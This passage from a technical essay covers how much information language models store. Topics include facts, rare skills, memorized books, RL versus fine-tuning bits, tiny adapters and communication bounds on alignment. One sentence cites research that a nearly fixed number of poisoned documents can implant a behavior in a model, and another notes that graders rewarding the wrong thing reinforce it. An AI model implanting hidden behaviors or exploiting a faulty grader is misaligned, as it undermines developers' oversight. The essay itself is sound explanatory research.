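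They also consider the best possible model that can hold C bits, where the frequency of the kth most common fact is proportional to k^(−1/α). Apart from constant factors, the extra loss from that fact is the smaller of k^(−1/α) and C^(−1/α). Common facts get enough capacity to bring their losses down to a similar level, while facts whose frequency is far below C^(−1/α) get none. With α = 0.5, doubling the capacity divides this cutoff frequency by four.

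Pan and colleagues tested the theory on biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Early in training, the loss fell for both common and rare people, presumably as the networks learned the language. It then fell for the most common people first and for rarer ones later. Even when fully trained, small networks failed on facts below a certain frequency, and this threshold was lower for larger networks. When everyone appeared equally often, increasing the network size hardly changed the loss until a critical size, where the loss dropped sharply, much as in the allocation example.

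### Rare skills and forgetting

Skills also compete for capacity. Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text in which they replaced a few scattered tokens with examples of an invented task. In one task, 100 arbitrary tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to compare two of them. In another, the tokens stood for numbers, and the model had to add two of them and give the remainder after division. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the other half to see whether they had learned the rule.

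Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. The larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks than the smaller ones did and could apply the rules to new pairs. On the addition task, only larger models with frequent examples learned to do this.

The spacing of examples mattered as well as their frequency. In one comparison, every run had the same total number of examples, but some runs had one in each batch and others had 100 at once every 100 batches. Models with long gaps between examples ended up with a higher loss. In the simplified network, a small model learned part of a rare task each time it appeared and lost it before the next appearance, while a larger model kept enough to build on.

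Huang and colleagues also used the OLMo models to show why small networks forget. They compared the weight changes caused by ordinary text with those that would best improve the comparison task, using a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the neurons most important to the task, similarity averaged 0.10 for a 20-million-parameter model and varied widely from batch to batch, while for a billion-parameter model it stayed close to zero. Ordinary text therefore kept disturbing the weights for the task in the small model but disturbed them little in the larger one.

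The 4-billion-parameter model trained on at most about 50 tokens per parameter, so these experiments don't show how well a model keeps rare skills after training on as much data as Llama 3 8B did. Rarity isn't always an obstacle. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small, nearly fixed number of documents can implant a behavior however large the dataset is.

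Training on new facts can make a network lose old ones, even if it already has a good recall mechanism. Zucchet and colleagues took a network that had learned facts about one group of people and trained it only on another group. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the first group while learning very little about the second. Further training on part of the original group didn't cause this loss, so the new facts were responsible, not the extra training.

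The attention patterns barely changed, which suggests that the damage was in the feed-forward layers. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the main effects in a tiny network with no attention layers. They also found that the original network began to make overconfident guesses about unfamiliar people as soon as it learned facts about familiar ones. New biographies therefore produced large errors at first, and correcting those errors disturbed the stored facts. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the network recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

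### Choosing what to store

If a dataset contains more facts than a network can hold, deleting some of them can increase the number the network learns. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show that networks trained on too many facts store fewer than their capacity allows, and that the shortfall is larger when some facts appear more often than others. They use the training loss to select data, limiting the number of facts and making their frequencies more equal. On artificial datasets, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit.

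A 110-million-parameter network trained on Wikipedia text with labeled facts memorized 1.3 times as many facts with data selection as with ordinary training. A 1.3-billion-parameter network trained on the full dataset matched that number. The comparison covers only facts about named entities, so the two networks may not match in other respects.

The result is compatible with the finding that uneven data speed up learning, because the two apply at different stages. Frequent repetition of a few facts helps a network develop a recall mechanism. Once it has one, further repetition of those facts uses training that could go to rarer ones. Evening out the frequencies helps most if the developer also removes facts that won't fit, because otherwise too many facts still compete for the same capacity.

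Another approach gives rare facts weights of their own. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes models that add a small block of extra parameters chosen to suit the document they are processing. In its tests, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters had an accuracy of 17% on the chemical elements mentioned least often in its training data. Adding memory parameters equal to 10% of the model's size raised this to 83%. Different documents use different blocks, so text on one subject is less likely to overwrite facts about another. But the blocks come from a larger bank, which in one experiment held 4.6 billion parameters for a model of 160 million, so part of the gain may come from extra capacity.

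Li divides a model's parameters into those for language, facts, and skills such as reasoning. Better training might reduce the capacity that skills require much more than the capacity that facts require. It might find a shorter procedure for solving equations, but it can't reduce the number of bits in a random founding year. This would explain why newer models reason better than older ones of the same size but don't recall a larger number of obscure facts. Nobody has measured the three shares, though, and the same weights may serve several purposes, so the division is only a way of thinking about the problem.

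### Why some books are stored almost whole

The same reasoning applies to exact wording. Storing a paragraph saves its code length every time it appears, so 10,000 copies save 10,000 times as much as one. Storing a text with enough copies can therefore save as much as learning a general pattern, even if the text's wording has no use anywhere else.

Llama 3 8B can have retained only about 0.002 bits per training token on average, so it has no room for all the text it processed. It does have room for any particular novel, because a novel of 100,000 tokens contains about 260,000 bits of unpredictable content, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's estimated capacity.

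In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly models store books. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used for training. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%.

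Meeting that cutoff requires an average probability of about 87% for each token. The 50 tokens then take no more than about 10 bits to encode, compared with around 130 for ordinary text at 2.6 bits per token. As a check, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the cutoff.

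Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but passages that met the memorization cutoff covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, coverage was below 0.4% at every cutoff reported. The model generated nearly all of *Harry Potter* from just the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", with a program repeatedly prompting it for the next passage. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced two entire books almost word for word.

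Repetition is the most obvious explanation, because people quote popular books all over the web. Several models from different companies had memorized the same famous passages from *Beloved*, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that many websites contain them. But they didn't count how often each book appeared in the training data, so they couldn't measure how much repetition contributes.

How much of a book a model memorizes also depends on the model's size and training. Llama 3.1 8B memorized far less than the 70-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which is nearly the same size, memorized about 6%. These figures depend partly on how much of the book is in the prompt. For *Beloved*, lengthening the prompts from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage from about 12.5% to nearly 80%, so a passage that a model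 doesn't reproduce from a short prompt may still be in its weights.

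## How much information does post-training add?

Llama 3.1 70B could memorize most of a novel because pretraining corrected its predictions at every token. Supervised fine-tuning also does this. Reinforcement learning supplies much less information per token, because an attempt may run to thousands of tokens and usually gets one score at the end.

### An answer and a grade

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. If training shows it the correct answer, that answer carries −log₂ p bits, which is its code length under the model. If the model makes its own attempt and receives a pass or a fail, the grade carries on average

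H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

H(p) is at most 1 bit, and it reaches 1 only when the model passes half of the time.

| Chance of a correct answer | Bits in the correct answer | Average bits in a pass/fail grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a pass carries the same 10 bits as the correct answer, but the model needs about a thousand attempts to get one. Each fail carries only about 0.0014 bits, so a thousand attempts supply about 11 bits in total, roughly as much as one example answer. Examples are more efficient because somebody else has already found the answer. Most of this advantage disappears if a developer produces the examples by sampling from the model and keeping the correct attempts.

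The last row gives the bits in the answer for a case where the model's favorite is right, so it doesn't mean that a grade can teach more than the answer. When the favorite is wrong, the true answer carries far more bits. If the model's confidence is accurate, the answer carries at least as many bits as the grade on average, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the grade.

Grades for several attempts at the same question also carry overlapping information. If eight attempts produce three different answers and only one answer can be correct, the grades can come out in only four ways, because either one of the three answers is correct or none is. Together the eight grades carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

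A million pass/fail episodes supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Llama 3 8B can hold about 30,000 times as much. The preference data Meta used in post-training have a similar limit. If the model wrote both answers, a person's choice between them adds at most one bit.

### One bit, millions of weights

An RL step carries only a few bits of information, even though it can change every weight in a model. *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains why.

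Most RL for language models uses policy-gradient algorithms, which make the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the average for that question. The difference is the attempt's advantage. In the simplest case, the update from one episode is

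update = advantage × ∇ log P(episode),

where ∇ log P(episode) is the direction that makes the episode more probable. This direction has as many components as the model has weights. But the model wrote the episode before anyone graded it, so the direction reveals nothing new about what the grader rewards. Only the advantage does, and it is a single number. If R is the unknown reward function, then

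I(update; R | history) ≤ H(advantage),

where I is the number of bits the update reveals about R, given the training so far. An advantage that can take B different values carries at most log₂ B bits.

Suppose Alice, the sender in prequential coding, wants to send Bob, the receiver, the result of a million-episode training run. If Bob already has the pretrained model, the questions, the training code and the random seed, he can generate every attempt himself and needs only the grades from Alice. She can therefore send the result in a million bits, one for each episode, however many weights the run changed.

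This would explain why RL works with very small adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 parameters.

A rank-1 adapter on every matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. In one experiment, the model attempted each of about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times, so the grades supplied at most 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning in this experiment and on a second set of problems. Schulman and his colleagues also calculate that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes and so received at most 5.3 million bits.

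In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind. Those with higher rank kept up for more steps, as we would expect if the adapters were running out of capacity.

Enough capacity doesn't guarantee successful training, though. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used RL to train Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on about 5,400 very difficult mathematics problems. A rank-1 adapter reached 79.3% accuracy and a rank-64 adapter 73.1%, but accuracy collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. A larger adapter can represent everything a smaller one can, so the collapse must come from the training process. Thinking Machines, which used different batch sizes and learning rates, saw no such collapse.

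The same method barely worked on Llama 3.1 8B, whose best LoRA result was 2.7%. Kazakov and Javat suggest that pretraining may be the reason, since Qwen3 trained on more than twice as many tokens. A simpler possibility is that Llama almost never solved these problems, so the grades carried very little information.

### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines took its capacity estimate, 2 bits per parameter, from the biography experiments, which trained whole networks. An adapter might hold less, because it can affect the output only through a network that stays fixed. Tan, Du and Feng measured this directly in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*

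The random-string test puts a pretrained model at a disadvantage because the model was trained to predict ordinary text. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, needs 1,068 bits on average to encode a 704-bit string. An adapter has to remove the excess bits before the method counts anything as stored.

The table shows the results for a network with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps.

| What training changed | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
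|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter on feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter on all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter on all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Adapters store somewhat less information per parameter than whole networks, and the amount depends on which layers they are on. With nearly the same number of parameters, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the feed-forward adapter stored 2.27 bits per parameter and the attention adapter stored 0.53, though the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate. The difference may arise because a feed-forward adapter directly changes the network's state at the position where the network makes a prediction,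 while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions.

Tan and colleagues found that rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per adapter parameter, and the amount stored was still rising when training stopped. At 2 bits per parameter, the 3-million-parameter adapter on Llama 3.1 8B could hold 6 million bits, nearly 20 times what the grades in the mathematics experiment could supply and slightly more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million. This estimate assumes that the rate holds for a model five times larger than any they tested.

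They also tested whether pretraining lets an adapter store more arbitrary data, and it didn't. With one trainable number added to scale the network's outputs, a rank-16 adapter stored 2.96 bits per parameter on a pretrained network and 3.23 on an untrained one with random weights. Without that number, the adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the pretrained network and only 0.71 on the untrained one, because the untrained network's output layer couldn't give any token a probability above about 2%, regardless of the adapter's weights.

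### What fine-tuning and RL store

Training may not store a dataset even when the parameters have room for it. Tan and colleagues trained two versions of the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, one with SFT and one with GRPO. Both training runs made three passes over 2,000 questions, and GRPO sampled eight answers per question on each pass.

On three-digit addition, the model answered 77% of new questions correctly before training. Accuracy rose to between 93.5% and 96% with SFT and to 94% with GRPO. To measure how much the adapters had stored about the particular training examples, Tan and colleagues compared the code-length savings on those examples with the savings on new ones. They then subtracted the same difference for control adapters trained on other additions, in case one set of questions was easier.

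SFT stored roughly 193 bits of information about its training examples, and GRPO stored roughly 57. Both amounts are tiny for an adapter with 2.2 million parameters. GRPO could often reinforce correct answers in this task because the model already produced them in most attempts.

Most questions in the second task asked for a detail from a personnel record in the prompt, but some asked for secret codes that were not in the prompt and that the model had no way of working out. SFT trained on the codes as target answers, while GRPO used them only to grade the model's attempts.

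The training data contained 18 two-digit codes of 6.6 bits each and 36 eight-digit codes of 26.4 bits each. SFT stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in the eight-digit codes. Repetition mattered more for the longer codes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an eight-digit code that appeared once in the data and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

GRPO stored none of the bits in either set. The model never sampled a correct eight-digit code, so there was nothing to reinforce. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, it made 1,536 attempts, of which between 0 and 10 were correct. The average code length for these codes fell from 9.1 to 8.9 bits. This small improvement counts as zero stored bits because a random guess among two-digit numbers takes only 6.6 bits.

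The experiment used one small model and artificial tasks, but it confirms that a one-bit grade limits RL most severely when the model rarely produces the answer, as the formula for H(p) predicts. This also matters for privacy, because RL is much less likely than SFT to store a private detail that the model wouldn't have produced anyway.

### Better reasoning from 13 parameters

If RL adds so little information, even rank-1 adapters should be larger than necessary. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small they could make an adapter. John Morris also led the random-string experiments on whole networks.

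Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which W has the strongest effect. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and every matrix in the model can share them. An adapter can therefore have any number of parameters, down to one.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems.

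| Trainable parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold at most 208 bits. The model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes, making 90,000 attempts in all, so training could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, at one bit per attempt. The adapter could store at most 208 of those bits, which were enough for most of the gain. RL may therefore need far less information for a task like this than the limit of a million bits for a million episodes.

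The size of the gain depends on how researchers test the model. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems, they used another research group's baseline, which put the model at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training. The 13-parameter adapter raised that to 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points instead of 15. Some of the 15-point gain may come from writing answers in a form the grader accepts. But training 13 parameters also raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 parameters raised it to 53.2%, and training every weight raised it to 55.2%.

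Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and RL mainly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Three other results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to come close to full fine-tuning. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. SFT needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL, because the example solutions used in SFT don't mark which tokens matter, so the model also learns their wording.

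All these results are for mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) found similar compressibility in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with an ordinary rank-64 adapter, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate the trained model and rounded each of the small adapter's parameters to one of five values. The small adapter kept 84–97% of the rank-64 adapter's accuracy and was on average about 15,000 times more compressible.

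Zhu and colleagues use the short description to guarantee a minimum accuracy on new questions, much as a short requential code limits a model's loss on new text. With m training questions, a compressed adapter of C bits and many attempts at each question, the expected accuracy on new questions can fall below the training accuracy by at most about

√(C ln 2 / 2m).

The full formula has other small terms and holds with 95% probability. For mathematics, m is about 456,000 and the reported penalty is 7–8 percentage points, which implies an adapter of several thousand bits, or about a kilobyte.

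The small adapter performed worse when trained with RL from the start than when trained to imitate the larger adapter, a method that gives feedback on every token. Describing an improvement can therefore take much less information than finding it.

Other measurements give looser limits. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adapters with 0.27–0.49% of a model's parameters match the accuracy of RL-trained models on two mathematics benchmarks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 20 to 35 million parameters. The experiments used a fixed rank and didn't look for the smallest adapter that would work.

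The table compares upper limits for different kinds of training. The figure for SFT multiplies Thinking Machines' rough estimate of 1 bit per token by the 5 billion tokens in Marin's SFT data. Most of those bits describe the exact wording of the answers.

| Training | Calculation | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, everything it retained | 8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
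| SFT on Marin's data | 5 billion tokens × 1 bit | 5 × 10⁹ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million episodes × 1 bit | 5.3 × 10⁶ |
| Mathematics RL on Llama 3.1 8B | 320,000 episodes × 1 bit | 3.2 × 10⁵ |
| RL with 13 parameters | 13 parameters × 16 bits | 208 |

### Bits per token

RL attempts take a lot of computation, so efficiency depends on the information per token as well as the total. Toby Ord makes this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

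Ord estimates that each token gives an untrained model about 16 bits of new information. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits for most of pretraining. RL with one pass/fail grade per 10,000 tokens supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, so by this estimate most of pretraining supplies 30,000 times as much information per token. If a long software task takes a million tokens, the maximum for RL falls to a millionth of a bit per token and the ratio rises to 3 million.

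Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, using estimates of 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. He counts about 32 bits per parameter, which gives a capacity of 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per training token. He is surprised by how well this matches the 3 bits each token supplies, and takes it as a sign that models learn much of the available information.

But 32 bits is the space used to store each parameter, and the measured capacity is only 3.6 bits. At that capacity, GPT-4 would have about 0.4 bits per token, and at 2 bits per parameter it would have only 0.2. These figures no longer match the information each token supplies, so they give no reason to think that pretraining absorbs most of it.

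Pretraining's advantage over RL is much smaller when pretraining is measured by the information the model retains. By the requential code's measure, models trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned about 0.05 bits per token. That is 500 times the maximum for RL with 10,000-token episodes, down from 30,000 times. Llama 3 8B retained at most 0.002 bits per token over its whole training run, which is 20 times the RL maximum. The RL maximum is a limit on the information supplied, so RL could retain much less.

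RL is least efficient when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples eight attempts at a time. Fewer than 1% of these groups will contain a success. The rest contain only failures, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes a similar amount of computation, a model starting from 1 in 100,000 will spend most of its training succeeding only rarely. Developers can avoid some of this waste by starting with easier problems and increasing the difficulty as the model improves.

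Ord suspects that scarce information makes RL narrow. It may produce excellent performance on the tasks developers choose, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining. He cites DeepMind's Atari agents, for which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He doesn't measure how broadly RL-trained models improve.

### Few bits, aimed at the task

RL can noticeably improve a language model within tens of steps, which seems surprising given how little information it supplies. One explanation is that most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with any particular task. A model learning to predict a worked solution has to predict the author's phrasing, notation and variable names as well as the reasoning. A grade in RL depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, so the far fewer bits that RL supplies concern the result the developer wants.

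The 13-parameter experiments support this explanation, because SFT on the same problems did much worse with the same tiny adapter. But a grade is also very noisy. It doesn't identify which of several thousand tokens led to success, and an attempt may pass because of a lucky guess or despite a mistake, which the update then makes more probable too. Much of this noise cancels out over many attempts, because useful steps are more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, while irrelevant steps are about equally common in both, but more attempts can't correct a grader that rewards the wrong thing.

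The explanation is also consistent with the limit. RL works well when a model needs only a few more bits of information to perform well, but it would be hopeless for teaching a network English from scratch.

Mid-training is therefore important. Ordinary web pages contain few records of someone using software over hundreds of steps, checking the results and recovering from errors. A developer can collect or generate such records and train the model to predict them token by token before RL begins. This supplies the many bits the model needs to attempt the task at all, so it has less left to learn from RL. Mid-training also makes the grades in RL more informative. If it raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, the average grade carries 0.47 bits instead of 0.011, about 40 times as much.

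### What the limit leaves out

The limit of one bit per episode applies to what training reveals about the reward function, not to how much a model's behavior can change. Suppose a model writes English and French equally well, and a developer rewards it for answering in French. Choosing between the two languages takes one bit, but afterwards nearly every token the model writes will be different.

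The limit also depends on the kind of feedback. A grader that scores partial success can supply more than one bit, and one that passes or fails each of 100 steps separately can supply up to 100 bits, though the model may not be able to use them all.

In many tasks, the model also receives information from its surroundings, such as an error message from a program it runs or a table from a database it queries. Bob would then need these replies as well as the grades to reproduce the attempts. An error message of several hundred bits can determine what the model writes next, and so what the update reinforces. The model could learn far more from the replies if the algorithm also trained it to predict them. Schulman and his colleagues acknowledge this and say that the one-bit figure may apply only to policy-gradient algorithms.

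AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the clearest case of learning a great deal from almost no outside data. It was given no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm. Finzi and colleagues point out that both are simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any human.

AlphaZero produced its own training data by playing against itself. At each position, it searched through possible continuations, then trained its network to predict the moves the search favored and the eventual winner. Each position therefore supplied a detailed target in addition to the game's result. Self-play also kept the opponent at AlphaZero's own level, so game results stayed hard to predict and therefore informative.

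Bob could recreate AlphaZero's networks from the rules, the training code and a random seed. Alice wouldn't need to send him the game results, because he could work out who had won. By that measure, the networks contain almost no information beyond a short program. But Bob would have to repeat all the computation. For people who can't do that, the trained networks contain a lot of information that they couldn't get in usable form from the rules. Epiplexity is meant to measure this kind of information.

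The same is possible in language-model RL when a program grades the outputs. A program that checks proofs can be short, but a model that makes millions of attempts to pass its checks may discover proof methods that nobody has written down.

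## Can a few further bits pick out values learned in pretraining?

A million pass/fail episodes supply at most 125 kilobytes of information, which seems far too little to describe everything people care about. But it may be enough if pretraining has already taught the model what people care about. Later training would then only need to supply a pointer, a short specification that picks out one concept or character the model already represents. A theorem about how much communication is required for alignment seems at first to rule this out.

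### Alignment as agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation. N agents, some of them people and some AI systems, have to agree about M objectives. Each objective is a function fⱼ that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1, such as how harmless an answer is. Every agent starts with its own prior (its initial beliefs about which states are likely) and some private information. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

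P(|Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where Eᵢ[fⱼ] is the score that agent i expects. In words, any two agents must expect nearly the same score, with high probability.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, whatever procedure the agents follow, they must exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

N is squared because every pair of agents must agree. Nayebi considers the number of objectives a more serious obstacle than the number of agents, since people mostly need AI systems to agree with them and care less whether the systems agree with one another.

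The theorem assumes ideal agents that reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and receive every message without noise. It is a worst-case result, stating only that agreement takes this many bits for some objectives. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, builds these hard objectives from private random numbers that the agents have to add up.

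In a simple version, Alice and Bob each draw a random number between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of the two. Before they talk, each can only guess that the other's number is about one half. To bring their expectations within 0.01 of each other, each can send 6 bits, which locate a number in one of 64 equal intervals. Agreement within 0.001 takes 9 bits each. A thousand such objectives take a thousand times as many bits, because the numbers in one objective give no information about the numbers in another.

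Human values are less random than this. Someone who objects when a doctor lies to a patient will probably object when a lawyer lies to a client, so the second judgment adds little information to the first. The theorem doesn't determine how many bits such related objectives require.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but a total that grows in proportion to M, the number of objectives, can still be manageable. At 12 bits each, a million unrelated objectives would take 12 million bits. That is more than twice what DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have received from its grades, but less than a thousandth of what Llama 3 8B can hold. The total becomes intractable if M is astronomically large, for example if each of exponentially many states of the world needs its own objective.

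Another of Nayebi's theorems shows where pretraining might help. It covers procedures in which no single bit changes anyone's beliefs too sharply, and in which the agents first establish a common prior in a particular way. With some conditions on what the agents know at the start, the minimum rises to the order of

M × N² × [D × ν + log(1/ε)] bits,

where D is the number of states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the first term in the brackets is 100,000, while the second is only about 7 for ε = 0.01. Reducing ν to 0.00001 shrinks the first term to 10. A model that has trained on a vast amount of human writing presumably starts with beliefs closer to people's than an untrained one, so much of this cost could disappear before post-training begins. Nayebi also uses a 2005 result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson,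 which shows that agents with a common prior can agree after a number of messages that doesn't depend on D at all.

Nayebi's remedy is to keep M small. Follow-up work proposes five objectives for an AI system, in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task well. But a model still has to know what counts as a lie or an irreversible effect, and it would learn most of that in pretraining too.

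### Does it matter when the bits arrive?

When Nayebi summarized the work on an internet forum, a commenter proposed a different remedy. Human values might be large, complex and fragile, the commenter argued, but a model with the right pointer might be able to deduce nearly all of them from its pretraining data, so developers would only have to supply the pointer afterwards. Nayebi replied that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of possibilities, and that constructing it means resolving the same ambiguity among M objectives during pretraining. On this view, the bound applies whether the bits are supplied during pretraining or afterwards. The commenter agreed, but added that 30 trillion tokens are about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to supply than others in practice.

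The reply is correct about the total. Let L(V) be the length of the shortest description of a set of values V, and L(W) the length of the shortest description of a pretrained model W. Let L(V | W) be the length of the shortest description of V for a receiver who already has W. This last quantity is a conditional description length, and it measures the pointer. Apart from a small constant,

L(V) ≤ L(W) + L(V | W),

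because one way to describe V is to describe the model first and then give the pointer.

If specifying V takes 100 million bits, the model and the pointer must therefore total at least 100 million bits. But Llama 3 8B probably contains several billion bits of structure, so even a 20-bit pointer satisfies the inequality. So does a pointer of 100 million bits, which we would expect if nothing in the model helped to specify V. Counting bits therefore can't settle how long the pointer must be, because that depends on what the model has learned.

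Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its opening characters, which take only 112 bits as plain text. A prompt this short can pick out a novel only if the model has already memorized it.

Nayebi's objection is strongest when values are independent. A hundred unrelated yes/no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, so a pointer to one set takes 100 bits, as many as writing out the answers. If people's answers follow patterns and the model has learned those patterns, far fewer sets are plausible and the pointer can be shorter.

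Pretraining can also shorten the pointer without settling which values are right. To predict text by monks, soldiers, advice columnists and con artists, a model has to learn something about what each of them wants. Pretraining then supplies the bits that describe these outlooks, and choosing among them afterwards takes far fewer bits than describing them.

### How long is a pointer?

The idea that values can be picked out with much less information than it takes to describe them is older than large language models. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that a message describing all the judgments a person would make could be finite but not small. Barnett also quotes a page from Arbital, a website about AI alignment, which suggests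 that a rule for working out human values from all the available evidence could be much simpler than a direct description of them. The same page adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed.

With a pretrained model, the pointer can use concepts the model has already learned instead of defining everything from scratch. If the model represents a million candidate sets of values and assigns them equal probability, choosing one takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). If the probabilities are unequal, more likely candidates take fewer bits to choose than less likely ones.

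Developers usually can't send those 20 bits directly, because they don't know how the model represents the candidates. They can instead give the model evidence, for example by having people compare pairs of answers. An ideal comparison divides the remaining candidates into two equally likely halves, and a correct label eliminates one half, so 20 such comparisons would be enough.

Real labels are sometimes wrong. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a comparison supplies at most

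1 − H(e) bits,

where H is the same function that gives the information in a pass/fail grade. For e = 0.3, that is 1 − 0.88, or about 0.12 bits, so picking one of a million candidates takes about 20 ÷ 0.12, or roughly 170 comparisons.

| Labels that are wrong | Bits per ideal comparison | Comparisons for a million candidates | Comparisons for a trillion candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 40 |
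| 10% | 0.53 | 38 | 75 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 170 | 340 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 690 | 1,370 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

These are minimums for an ideal procedure, and near-certainty takes somewhat more. Even so, the numbers are small compared with the many thousands of comparisons developers can collect. Going from a million candidates to a trillion only doubles the minimum. If the amount of information were the only difficulty, post-training could easily choose among the values a model represents.

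The calculation assumes that the right candidate is among the million, that the comparisons distinguish it from the others, and that the errors are independent. The first assumption depends on what pretraining teaches, and the other two depend on the people who choose and label the comparisons.

### Why a surplus of tokens doesn't make every bit cheap

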